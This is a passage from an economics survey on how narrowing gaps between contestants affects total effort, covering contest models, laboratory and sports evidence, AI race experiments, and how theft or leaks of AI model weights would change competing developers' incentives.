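The all-pay best-of-three shows why discounting and a penalty for losing both matter. Suppose the loser's payoff is −1. Level contestants compete so hard in the third battle that each expects a payoff of −1, the same as losing. Without discounting, a contestant who is one battle down therefore gains nothing by reaching one all. But if a loss one battle later counts for 10% less, reaching one all is worth −0.9 today, and the laggard will fight for the 0.1 gained by delaying the loss. A company facing bankruptcy or a country facing conquest may therefore keep fighting when a contestant with nothing to lose would quit.

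### Innovation without a finish line

Most firms sell products while they do research, rather than racing for a single patent. A better product earns more until a rival matches it. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2001) model an industry with two such firms, in which a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can pull ahead.

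In the simplest version, no firm can get more than one step ahead, because the laggard can freely copy everything except the leader's latest step. The leader therefore does no research, which reverses the pattern in the patent race. Level firms do research because the next step would take them out of competition with an equal. If a research rate of n costs n²/2 per unit of time, and the discount rate is r, each level firm chooses the rate at which

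n²/2 + r·n = (leader's profit) − (profit when level)

Suppose the leader earns 1 per unit of time, the laggard earns nothing, and the discount rate is 10%. If competition is mild and level firms earn 0.4 each, each does research at a rate of 1.00. If they cut prices until neither earns anything, the rate rises to 1.32. Level firms do more research when competition is fierce because they earn less by staying level.

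By contrast, fierce competition lowers the research rate of a laggard, whose reward for the next step is to become level. The rate is 0.63 when competition is mild and 0.52 when it is fierce. The drop is steeper for firms that discount the future heavily. At a discount rate of 100%, the laggard's rate falls from 0.31 to 0.15.

Closing the gap raises the industry's total research from 0.63 to 2.00 under mild competition and from 0.52 to 2.64 under fierce competition. The increase is so large partly because this version assumes that leaders do no research. If they did some, as in the patent race, there would be less room for an increase.

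### Help that contestants expect

A contestant has less reason to get ahead if it expects that its rival can catch up without effort. In the best-of-three lottery, for example, an outsider might give the loser of the first battle an automatic win, which makes the score one all.

If neither contestant expected the help, they have already put a total effort of 0.33 into the first battle and put another 0.50 into the decider. That makes 0.83, compared with an average of 0.64 without help. If both knew from the start that the help was coming, winning the first battle would be pointless, so neither would put any effort into it and the total would be 0.50. If they thought the help had an even chance of coming, they would put half the usual effort into the first battle, and the total would average 0.57.

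The same help raises total spending by 29% if it is a surprise and lowers it by 22% if it is certain. Contestants compete equally hard in both cases once the score is level, so the whole difference comes from what they spent before then.

Meyer (1992), in *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, concluded that when two equally able workers compete in two successive periods, the firm gains by tilting the second contest slightly toward the winner of the first. This raises effort in the first period, whereas favoring the early loser would reduce it.

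Two lottery contests, the first for a prize of 0.4 and the second for a prize of 1, can illustrate her reasoning. Together, the workers spend 0.20 on the first and 0.50 on the second. If the judges weight efforts in the second contest so that one worker wins it 55% of the time, spending there falls only to 0.495, since a small departure from even odds barely reduces effort. But the favored worker's expected payoff is now 0.10 higher than the other's.

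If the early winner gets this advantage, the first contest is worth 0.5 instead of 0.4 and draws spending of 0.25. If the early loser gets it, the first contest is worth 0.3 and draws 0.15. Total spending is 0.745 when the rule favors the winner, 0.70 when it favors neither, and 0.645 when it favors the loser.

This argument applies only to leads that contestants have to work for. If a worker is ahead because of natural talent, no effort went into creating the gap, so closing it does not discourage effort to get ahead. The effect also depends on whether the follower pays for the leader's result. Grossman and Shapiro note that the prospect of licensing may speed up or slow down the early stage of a patent race, depending on how the firms split the gains. A leader who expects a fee has an extra reason to finish that stage first. If the follower instead got the leader's result for free half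 the time, the starting speed in their two-stage race would halve, from 0.36 to 0.18 in the worked case.

However, the prospect of laggards catching up need not slow technical progress. Aghion, Harris and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always raises growth because it makes firms level more often, but too much lowers growth.

### Two AI firms that share a risk of disaster

In all of these models, a contestant that falls behind loses only its own prize or profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two AI firms whose progress can destroy the profits of both, and ask when the firms would slow down without government intervention. They wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, after the head of Anthropic had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up.

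Each firm chooses a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, never falls and may rise as that firm moves further above the threshold.

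Development costs nothing. With capabilities A1 and A2, the first firm's profit per unit of time is

exp(α·A1 − β·A2)

where α is larger than β. A firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and if both advance equally, both earn more. Firms discount future profits at a rate of r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races, and a firm that is ahead chooses whether and when to stop and wait for its rival. Once level firms reach the safety threshold, they advance together at its speed. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race.

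Which pattern can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. There are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and level firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

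The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below it, racing is worth the danger even when the rival races too. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring this about alone. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favor pacing.

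A follower has good reason to race even in the pacing equilibrium. Danger depends on how capable the leading firm is, so the follower's progress raises its own profits without adding risk until it catches up. The follower's racing also makes the leader more willing to wait, because the wait will be shorter. Once the firms are level, any further advance by either moves the frontier. An advance that takes the frontier above the threshold endangers both firms, so holding back is worthwhile for each if the other does the same.

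Closing a gap can therefore slow both firms. Take the same values, a discount rate of 3, and a constant hazard of 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. A leader at the threshold with a lead of G compares two payoffs, measured against its current profits:

waiting: 1/3 + (1/15)·exp(−6G)

racing forever: 1/2.9

Waiting is better if the lead is less than about 0.29, which is what a firm gains in 0.29 units of time at full speed. With a lead of 0.5, both firms race, and both would drop to half speed if the follower suddenly drew level. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is already moving at half speed, so only the follower would slow down if it drew level.

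This slowdown requires the firms to be close to the safety threshold. In the same example, if the frontier is more than about 0.06 above the threshold, level firms race too, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. The slowdown also requires the firms to be in the pacing equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.9, racing is an equilibrium too, and if the firms are in that one, closing the gap changes neither firm's speed. The theory does not determine which equilibrium they would be in, or whether a theft would make them stop trusting each other and start racing.

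Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model to firms that see a rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a new system. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before the other responds. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, level firms can keep pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time.

Their model differs from the contest models above in ways that limit what we can learn from it about leveling. Development is free, so a laggard never gives up to save money, and catching up cannot restore effort lost to discouragement. In the racing equilibrium, both firms are already at top speed, so the increase in effort that Grossman and Shapiro found cannot occur. No other firms can enter, and safety improves at the same rate whatever the two firms do. Each firm's capability grows only through its own development, so the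 model excludes theft and leaks. The model can be used to compare the firms' behavior before and after a sudden jump by the follower, as in the example, but not to determine how a leader would behave if it expected one.

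## Evidence from laboratories, sport and industry

Whether narrowing the gap in ability raises total effort depends on how both contestants respond, but many studies measure only one contestant's response. For example, a study of golf might show that ordinary players do worse when a champion takes part, without showing how hard the champion tries. Laboratory experiments can record what both contestants spend, although the sums are usually small and the participants new to the game. Field studies have higher stakes and experienced contestants, but they mostly observe results, which depend on skill and nerves as well as effort.

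### An experiment that measures both sides

For *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm ran lottery contests with 192 students in Munich in 2015. In every round, they paired the students at random and gave each 600 points, worth €6, to keep or spend on lottery tickets. In the level contests, a point bought one ticket for either student. In the unequal contests, it bought two tickets for one student and one for the other. The prize was 200 points for the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points for the last 10.

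The table compares the average points students spent with the lottery model's prediction. It covers only the later rounds, after the students had time to learn.

| | Prize of 200, predicted | Prize of 200, actual | Prize of 1,000, predicted | Prize of 1,000, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each student in a level contest | 50 | 60 | 250 | 260 |
| Weaker student in an unequal contest | 44 | 54 | 222 | 191 |
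| Stronger student in an unequal contest | 44 | 59 | 222 | 259 |
| Total, level contest | 100 | 121 | 500 | 521 |
| Total, unequal contest | 89 | 113 | 444 | 450 |

With the larger prize, level pairs spent 16% more than unequal pairs, slightly above the predicted 12.5%. With the smaller prize, they spent only 7% more. In both cases, most of the difference came from the weaker student, although the model predicts that both students cut back equally.

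March and Sahm tested each side's spending separately but not the totals. With the larger prize, the weaker students spent 27% less than students in level contests, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They spent 10% less with the smaller prize, but that difference is statistically significant only after adjusting for personal traits such as age and attitude to risk. All the data come from eight sessions, a small number when people in the same session influence one another.

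People in contest experiments usually spend more than theory predicts. The students in the level contests overspent by 21% when the prize was small and by 4% when it was large, but on average the gap between contestants still reduced total spending. In a 1998 experiment, Davis and Reilly found overspending in both lottery contests and all-pay auctions, but less of it when one contestant valued the prize more highly than the others. If this pattern is typical, the models may understate how much a gap reduces spending.

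Spending also changed with experience. In the first five rounds with the small prize, unequal pairs spent more than level pairs (156 points against 143), but in the last five they spent less (104 against 116). Contestants in a one-time contest may behave more like participants in the early rounds.

With the large prize, the effect of the gap instead shrank over time. The weaker students spent an average of 155 points in the first three rounds and 230 in the last three. But these were different students, because March and Sahm gave the weaker role first to the more cautious half of each session and then to the less cautious half, and cautious students spent less when the prize was large. The later rounds in the table include both halves, so the switch does not distort those averages.

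### The laggard's effort

Most studies that measure the laggard's effort or performance find that a gap reduces it. March and Sahm cite two other laboratory studies with this result. In a 2016 experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora, people whose costs were twice their rival's spent much less than people in level contests. Fonseca's 2009 experiment, with a larger gap in ability, also found a drop.

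Weaker contestants can also choose not to enter. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, asked 69 American undergraduates to add up numbers by hand for five minutes at a time. Before each session, the students saw how three earlier participants had performed. They could then compete against those three for a $20 prize or take 40 cents per correct answer. When the best of the four won the whole prize, a very strong rival discouraged others from entering. When the contestants shared the prize in proportion to their correct answers, more of the weaker students entered and total achievement was higher.

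The rivals in this experiment were recordings, so they could not react to anyone's decision to enter. The design therefore isolates the potential entrant's response to a gap, but it cannot show what happens to total effort once the leader responds. Even students who stayed out had a reason to work, because each correct answer earned 40 cents.

The best field evidence on laggards comes from professional darts, where Brox and Goller analyzed 4,776 matches from 2010 to 2020. Darts players throw separately, so an opponent cannot interfere as in tennis. Brox and Goller measured performance by a player's average points per three darts over the first nine darts of each leg, when players have few tactical choices, and ability by the same kind of average over the previous two years. Their method relies on the tournament draw, which makes the strength of a player's opponent partly random.

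A one-standard-deviation increase in the ability gap, about 5% of the weaker player's ability, lowered that player's average by about 0.75 points. This effect is noticeable, since the two players in a match differed by about 5 points on average. It also appeared when the gap was moderate, although Brox and Goller note that earlier work had suggested that only large gaps discourage the weaker player.

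Brox and Goller also studied a kind of head start. The player who throws first has an advantage, because that player always has at least as many darts as the opponent in which to finish. When the weaker player threw first, that player's average rose by about 0.7 points, and the favorite's chance of winning fell by about 7 percentage points. The boost to the weaker player was larger when the two were further apart in ability. The right to throw first goes to whoever lands one dart closest to the center of the board before the match, so it is not random. They adjusted for ability, experience and differences between individual players, but a player who wins that throw may just be playing well that day.

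Studies of other sports have found similar results. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Sunde found in 2009 that wider gaps in ability in professional tennis affected underdogs more than favorites. Effort is hard to measure in tennis, because an underdog may lose more games because they try less or because the favorite plays better.

Brown's 2011 study of professional golf found that other players performed worse when a superstar such as Tiger Woods took part. Woods chose which tournaments to enter, so simply comparing tournaments with and without him could confuse his effect with that of difficult courses. Brown reduced this problem by using Woods's unexpected absences. But the study concerns the other players, so it cannot show whether Woods tried less when his rivals did.

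There is also evidence that strong rivals can make people perform better. In a 2016 study that Brox and Goller cite, Ammann, Horsch and Oesch found that a sudden change in one chief executive's status improved the performance of competing executives. However, executives have many reasons to react to a rival's success and may not be competing with that person for any single prize.

### The leader's effort

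The evidence that leaders ease off is much weaker. In the Munich experiment, stronger students spent almost exactly as much as students in level contests. In a 2010 experiment, Anderson and Freeborn also found no significant change when one contestant was twice as able as the other.

These results fit the lottery model better than they seem to. When one contestant is twice as able, the model predicts that each side spends only 11% less than in a level contest. With the large prize in Munich, that is a drop of 28 points. March and Sahm estimated a drop of 1 point, with a standard error of about 22, so their data are compatible with both no response and the full predicted response. But the weaker students' drop of 69 points, with a standard error of about 12, is clearly larger than the model predicts.

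Leaders do seem to spend less when the gap is wider. When the cost ratio in Rockenbach and Waligora's experiment rose from 2 to 4, both sides spent less than in a level contest. The lottery model predicts this, with spending 36% lower at a ratio of 4 than in a level contest. Fonseca found that leaders cut back at a smaller gap, but the prize was only 20 pence.

March and Sahm suggest that stronger contestants keep trying because they expect to win and would be disappointed to lose, which makes the prize worth more to them than its cash value. Weaker contestants have lower expectations, so losing disappoints them less. This explanation fits the results, but March and Sahm did not measure disappointment.

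In darts, the stronger player's average rose by about 0.25 points for each standard deviation by which the gap in ability widened. It rose by about 0.6 points in the first half of a match, with no clear effect in the second half. When Brox and Goller split the players by world ranking, they found a significant improvement only among the higher-ranked ones. Favorites in unequal matches also won more often than bookmakers' odds implied, as one would expect if the gap affected how well both players threw.

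A higher score need not mean more effort. Brox and Goller think strong players may choke under the pressure of a close match, so they might try harder against an equal but throw worse. They also suggest that a favorite may try hard against a much weaker opponent for fear of regretting a loss. They cannot distinguish between the two explanations with their performance data, and only the second implies that a wide gap in ability makes the favorite try harder.

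Some strong contestants hold back when winning is worth less. Favorites in darts matches performed worse when they expected a strong opponent in the next round, which makes reaching that round less valuable. In one estimate, each additional point in the expected opponent's average lowered the favorite's average by about 0.06 points. The weaker player's performance did not change detectably.

Leaders may also try less hard when measures favor their rivals. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested two such measures in laboratory all-pay auctions. One caps bids, so the stronger contestant cannot outbid the weaker one by a wide margin. The other awards the prize to the weaker contestant in a tie. Both made weaker contestants less discouraged, but stronger contestants bid less aggressively, which offset the benefit, according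 to Brox and Goller. In darts, however, favorites showed no significant response when the weaker player threw first.

### Total effort

*Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit*, a 2016 article on competition experiments, summarizes earlier work as showing that inequality lowers investment overall, especially by weaker contestants. The results of individual experiments are less uniform.

Schotter and Weigelt (1992), in *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action*, compared two kinds of policy in laboratory tournaments. Equal opportunity laws, which require the same rules for everyone, raised the effort of all subjects. Affirmative action, which favors the disadvantaged side, raised effort when that side's costs were much higher but lowered it when they were only slightly higher, possibly because help suited to a large disadvantage can overcompensate for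 a small one.

The effect of inequality also depends on its source. In *Investing Even in Uneven Contests*, Hart, Avrahami and colleagues (2015) had the same people play both equal and unequal contests, so the comparison does not depend on two groups of people being alike. Participants invested less when one had a larger budget than the other, but their investments did not change detectably when one stood to win a larger prize.

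A smaller budget can reduce total effort without discouraging anyone, because a contestant may run out of money. The result for prizes is therefore a more direct test of the discouragement effect, and it does not support the effect. Hart and colleagues found that people's changes from one round to the next fitted a simple pattern of regret, in which they reacted after each win or loss to having invested too much or too little. People who play this way may respond only weakly to an opponent's incentives, which could explain why unequal prizes had so little effect.

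In *Inequality and competitive effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) report the strongest evidence against the claim that leveling abilities raises total effort. They compared two-player Tullock contests with unequal budgets, abilities or prize values. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, and according to Chowdhury and colleagues it was higher even than in the equal contest. Stronger players spent about the same in every version. Weaker players spent more than equal players did when the difference was in ability, but less when it was in budget or prize value.

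This conflicts with the Munich experiment, where weaker students spent less than students in level contests. A follow-up study by Fallucchi and colleagues, which varied the size of the ability gap, may explain the difference. Disadvantaged players were volatile and either gave up or matched their opponents, so their average spending depends on how many of them choose to compete. The Munich data also fit this pattern, since spending varied much more among weaker students than among stronger ones. With the large prize, the standard deviation was 209 points for the weaker students and 141 for the stronger.

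Fallucchi and colleagues attribute the behavior to a desire to win that is separate from the desire for money. Someone who wants to beat a favored opponent for its own sake may treat a disadvantage as a challenge. A company that answers to investors might behave differently, although its managers could feel the same way about a rival.

A gap in ability between teams can also intensify competition. *Not all group members are created equal*, an experiment by Fallucchi, Fatas, Kölle and Weisel, compared contests between two uniform groups with contests in which abilities differed. Differences within a group had no noticeable effect on competition, but when the groups differed from each other, they competed significantly harder, behaved more erratically and earned less. Research organizations are also groups, so this evidence is at least as relevant to them as evidence from contests between two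 individuals.

Helping weaker contestants need not reduce performance. In *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2009) paired children from two schools that had given their pupils different amounts of training in a task. Some of the less trained children received either a fixed bonus or one proportional to their output, designed to give them an even chance of winning. Performance did not fall, contrary to the concern that compensating for a disadvantage makes people slacken. This is a weaker result than a rise in total effort.

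In professional sport, the effect on the total is small at most. Widening the gap in a darts match by one standard deviation lowered the two players' combined average by about 0.2 points out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance. In the first half of the match, the weaker player's losses and the stronger player's gains canceled out. In the second half, the combined average dropped by about 0.5 points, which is statistically significant. When the weaker player threw first, the combined average rose by about 0.3 points, just short of significance.

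The lottery model would not predict a large effect in darts either. The average favorite had roughly a 64% chance of winning, about 28 percentage points more than the opponent. At those odds, contestants in a lottery contest would exert 8% less effort than in an even match, and trying 8% harder will raise a professional player's score by less than 8%.

Handicaps in other sports have had clearer benefits. In a 2012 study of amateur golf by Jörg Franke, players performed better under rules that adjusted for differences in ability. In horse racing, handicapping the favorites makes other horses more likely to win, but the heavier load would have that effect even if effort stayed the same.

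The laboratory studies disagree about total effort mainly because weaker contestants respond differently to a gap in ability. Closing the gap raises total effort when it had been making them give up, even if the stronger contestant hardly reacts, but can lower total effort when it had been making them try harder.

### Workplaces and industries

Evidence from businesses is thinner and less direct. Brox and Goller describe a 2014 study by Chan, Li and Pierce that used data from sales departments. It found that mixing strong and weak salespeople lowered a firm's performance when the firm paid each person individually, but raised it when the firm paid them as a team, which gives strong salespeople a reason to help weak ones. Only the individual scheme resembles a contest, and only if the salespeople compete for the same customers.

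Gross (2020) studied logo design competitions, which are closer to research. Clients rated designs while a competition was still open, so designers could learn how they stood. Some competition improved their creative work, but very intense competition harmed it. A closer contest may therefore make people work harder without improving what they produce.

Aghion and colleagues (2005) described a similar pattern for whole industries, where innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite this curve as a reason to expect that competition stimulates innovation only under some conditions. However, the curve relates innovation to the intensity of competition, not directly to the technological gap between firms.

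The step-by-step model of innovation illustrates the difference. In the earlier example, a leader earns 1 and a laggard nothing. The table extends that example to very mild competition, where level firms earn 0.9 each, and also shows average research over time.

| Profit of each level firm | Total research when level | Total research with a gap | Share of time level | Average research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
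| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 24% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2.64 | 0.52 | 16% | 0.87 |

Average research rises and then falls as competition becomes fiercer, much like the industry curve. The fiercest competition makes level firms do the most research, but one of them soon gets ahead, and the firms then spend most of their time with a gap between them, so average research falls.

When competition is very mild, closing the gap lowers research from 1.00 to 0.72, because level firms have little to gain from pulling ahead. A curve that plots only competition against innovation does not show whether closing a gap would raise or lower research in a given industry. Testing the main claim would require comparing research in the same industry before and after its firms drew level, with competition equally intense in both periods.

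### AI race games

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave when they can go faster by taking risks. Their main analysis covers 338 people who played in pairs as competing technology developers. In each round, a participant chose between Safe development, which advanced one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

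The participant who had advanced further won a prize of 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser got no prize but faced no risk of a setback and kept the points from each round.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. They had also expected participants' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but this was not the case. They then explored the data for other patterns and found that people who were behind chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead.

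The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both participants had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of extra lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out participants' first-round behavior. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the coefficients imply a slight effect in the opposite direction. The researchers found the pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

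The rules could also produce this behavior without any fear of falling behind. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. If a participant is sure to win, one more Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to their risk of losing everything, an average loss of at least 10 points. If they are sure to lose, it earns them 1.4 extra points at no risk. A participant who is behind and only wants to earn as much as possible therefore has good reason to choose Unsafe, even without hoping to catch up.

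The opponent's last move predicted a participant's choice more reliably. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. This resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm that is level with its rival benefits from holding back only while the rival does the same.

The experiment measures risk-taking rather than effort, because Unsafe development earns more in each round and takes no extra work. It therefore does not test whether closing a gap raises total effort. The analysis also cannot show how a gap affects the two participants' combined risk-taking, because one person's lead is the other's deficit. The estimates imply that when the gap narrows by a step, the leader becomes more likely to choose Unsafe and the laggard less likely, and these changes roughly cancel.

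Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven versions of large language models in place of people and added races with three to five players. The models had no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could still respond differently to being ahead or behind. Adding players did not consistently raise or lower the share of Unsafe choices.

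Pham and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the game. Some could state the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to report a choice, could change their later moves even though the rules stayed the same. The models' choices are therefore weak evidence about how AI developers would respond to a closing gap.

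## What a theft changes in the contest

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Stealing the leader's weights, or the methods behind them, may make a trailing developer's own research cheaper, and it gives that developer progress it would otherwise have had to pay for. If the theft continues, the leader's new work also helps the thief. If rivals can copy whatever the winner builds, winning is worth less. These changes do not all affect total effort in the same direction.

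### Cheaper research

AI models now do part of the work of developing better models. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research "intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed.

A thief with a model like this gets more research out of the same staff, which lowers its unit cost. In the base example of the lottery contest, a theft that cuts the laggard's unit cost from 4 to 2 raises total effort from 0.20 to 0.33.

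But stealing software does not give the laggard chips. If computing makes up half of the laggard's unit cost, and the stolen model halves only the other half, the unit cost falls from 4 to 3 and total effort rises only to 0.25.

The laggard may also be using all the computing power it can get. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model that could match the best. Huawei could supply only 16,000. Cheaper staff time would not let such a company run more experiments, so a stolen model would help only if it let the company get more out of each chip. Suppose the laggard's chips limit it to 0.04 units of effort and the stolen model doubles that limit. The laggard then supplies 0.08 units, the leader raises its effort from 0.16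 to 0.20 in response, and total effort rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

One can use a model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, to work out how far a shortage of computing power holds a thief back. Gan follows AI developers from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this period and grows at a rate of

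φ(F)·√(x·K)

Here K is the developer's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it uses for research. Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold from start to end because better models help more. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the pace. Gan chose these values to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data.

A leader that puts half its computing power into research gets through the period in 18 months and is halfway after about 15. Suppose a laggard starts at the same time with an eighth as much computing power and also puts half of it into research. It needs 31.5 months, so it finishes 13.5 months after the leader. If it steals the leader's model when the leader is halfway, it draws level that day but still finishes more than four months behind, because it has less computing power to use with the model. An eightfold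 gap in computing power is plausible, since Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to run its research intern on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total.

### Progress that the thief did not pay for

In the calculation above, the laggard's own research had, by the time of the theft, taken it as far as the leader had got after about 7 months. The theft therefore also gave the laggard about 8 months' worth of the leader's progress. Whether this head start raises or lowers effort depends on the contest's rule.

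In a lottery contest, let s1 and s2 be the stocks of past progress that the leader and the laggard bring with them, and x1 and x2 their new effort. Each unit of new effort costs both sides 1. The leader's chance of winning is

(s1 + x1)/(s1 + s2 + x1 + x2)

and the first-order conditions are

V·(s2 + x2)/(s1 + s2 + x1 + x2)² = 1

V·(s1 + x1)/(s1 + s2 + x1 + x2)² = 1

Both can hold only if s1 + x1 equals s2 + x2, so each side works until its old and new progress add up to the same amount. Substituting this back into either condition gives an amount of V/4. The leader therefore adds V/4 − s1 and the laggard adds V/4 − s2, and total new effort is

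x1 + x2 = V/2 − s1 − s2

This holds as long as neither stock is larger than V/4. A leader whose stock is larger than V/4 does no new work.

Suppose the prize is 1, the leader has a stock of 0.20 and the laggard has 0.05. The leader adds 0.05 units and the laggard adds 0.20, for a total of 0.25. If the laggard steals enough to raise its stock to 0.20, it adds only 0.05, and total new effort drops to 0.10. The laggard cuts its own effort by the full amount it stole. The leader still adds 0.05, and the odds are still even, because the laggard would have caught up by its own effort without the theft.

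New effort falls after the theft because the two sides' combined stock is larger, so one more unit of work makes less difference to either side's share. The gap between their stocks has no effect here. Two contestants with stocks of 0.125 each would also supply 0.25 units of new effort.

This result depends on the cost of effort. If x units of new effort cost x²/2, the same theft lowers total new effort only from 0.88 to 0.82. If the thief's unit cost is higher than the leader's, total new effort can rise. With unit costs again at 1 for the leader and 4 for the laggard, and stocks of 0.10 and 0.01, the leader adds 0.06 units and the laggard 0.03. If the laggard then steals enough to match the leader's stock, it adds no effort of its own, because more effort isn't worth the cost. The leader, now facing a much stronger rival, nearly doubles its new effort to 0.116. Total new effort therefore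 rises from 0.09 to 0.116, while total spending falls from 0.18 to 0.116.

In a tournament with noise, only the difference between the two sides' progress matters, so a larger combined stock discourages neither side. In the earlier tournament where the distribution of luck had a single peak at zero, total effort doubles if the laggard steals enough to erase the 20-unit lead.

In Gan's model too, a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize follows the logit rule, with arrival dates in place of effort. A year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. When the laggard with an eighth of the computing power steals the leader's model halfway through, the leader's chance in a two-way race falls from 73% to 58%. Because the race is closer, each side gains about a quarter more from finishing a little sooner.

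Which rule fits AI better depends on what the developers are competing for. If customers divide their spending according to the products' relative quality, stolen progress makes further improvements count for less, as in the lottery. If most of the prize goes to the first developer to reach some milestone, the gap between developers matters more, and the theft is more likely to make them compete harder.

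### A leak that continues

A single theft gives a rival work that the leader has already done. An ongoing leak also gives the rival part of the leader's future work, so each unit of new effort adds less to the leader's advantage.

Suppose two developers compete under the logit rule and the leader has a 71% chance of winning. The gain from a unit of new work is proportional to 0.71 × 0.29, or 0.206. If the laggard draws level, this figure rises to 0.25 for both sides, or 21% more. Now let a share λ of the leader's new work reach the laggard. Each unit of work then moves the leader ahead by only 1 − λ, and its gain is proportional to

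0.25·(1 − λ)

which equals 0.206 when λ is about 18%. With a larger leak, the leader has less reason to work than it had before the laggard caught up. The thief's own work does not leak, so it still gains 21% more from each unit than before. The table gives the gains as percentages of what they were before the theft, on the assumption that the two sides stay level.

| Share of the leader's new work that leaks | Leader's gain from new work | Laggard's gain from new work | Average of the two |
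|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121% | 121% | 121% |
| 18% | 100% | 121% | 110% |
| 35% | 79% | 121% | 100% |
| 50% | 61% | 121% | 91% |
| All | 0% | 121% | 61% |

If costs grow with the square of effort, each side's effort is proportional to its gain, and total effort is higher than before the theft unless more than about 35% of the leader's new work leaks. In practice, a large leak would also push the laggard ahead, which would further reduce both sides' gains.

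A leak does more harm to effort in a lottery contest. If two level contestants have unit costs of 1, total effort with a leak of λ is

2V/(2 + λ)²

For a prize of 1, a leak of 18% lowers total effort from 0.50 to 0.42. Both sides cut back equally, the leader because part of its effort helps its rival and the laggard because it gains some progress without effort.

These calculations treat leaked work as finished progress handed to the laggard. Leaked methods could also make the laggard's own research more productive, which would give it another reason to try harder. Sorokin and Matros call this empowerment. They add that a rule based on the difference in effort plus ordinary single-peaked luck, such as the logit rule, cannot produce empowerment at every level of effort. A modeler who thinks empowerment matters has to include it some other way. In Gan's equation for research, for example, φ(F)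 makes better models more useful to whoever has them.

### If every developer published everything

Gan also considers the case where every developer publishes all its findings on how to make AI more capable as soon as it has them. This would be a complete leak from every developer to all the others. Gan concludes that it would remove the contest.

In Gan's main case, three equal laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to put into research. Faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy what all of them stand to gain. Slower research leaves more time to learn how to make the systems safe. This danger is the only reason a laboratory has to hold back, because the model leaves out the customer revenue that it gives up by doing research. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by at least

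N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. With Gan's numbers, this threshold is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the second term, which reflects the contest.

With full publication, all the laboratories work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, so each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does, and the second term disappears. Each laboratory's research also makes the others' models more capable, so each takes into account all of the danger its research adds instead of a third of it. That reduces the first term from N·r to r. The threshold falls to 0.25% a month, the same as if the laboratories chose a common speed to maximize their joint payoff.

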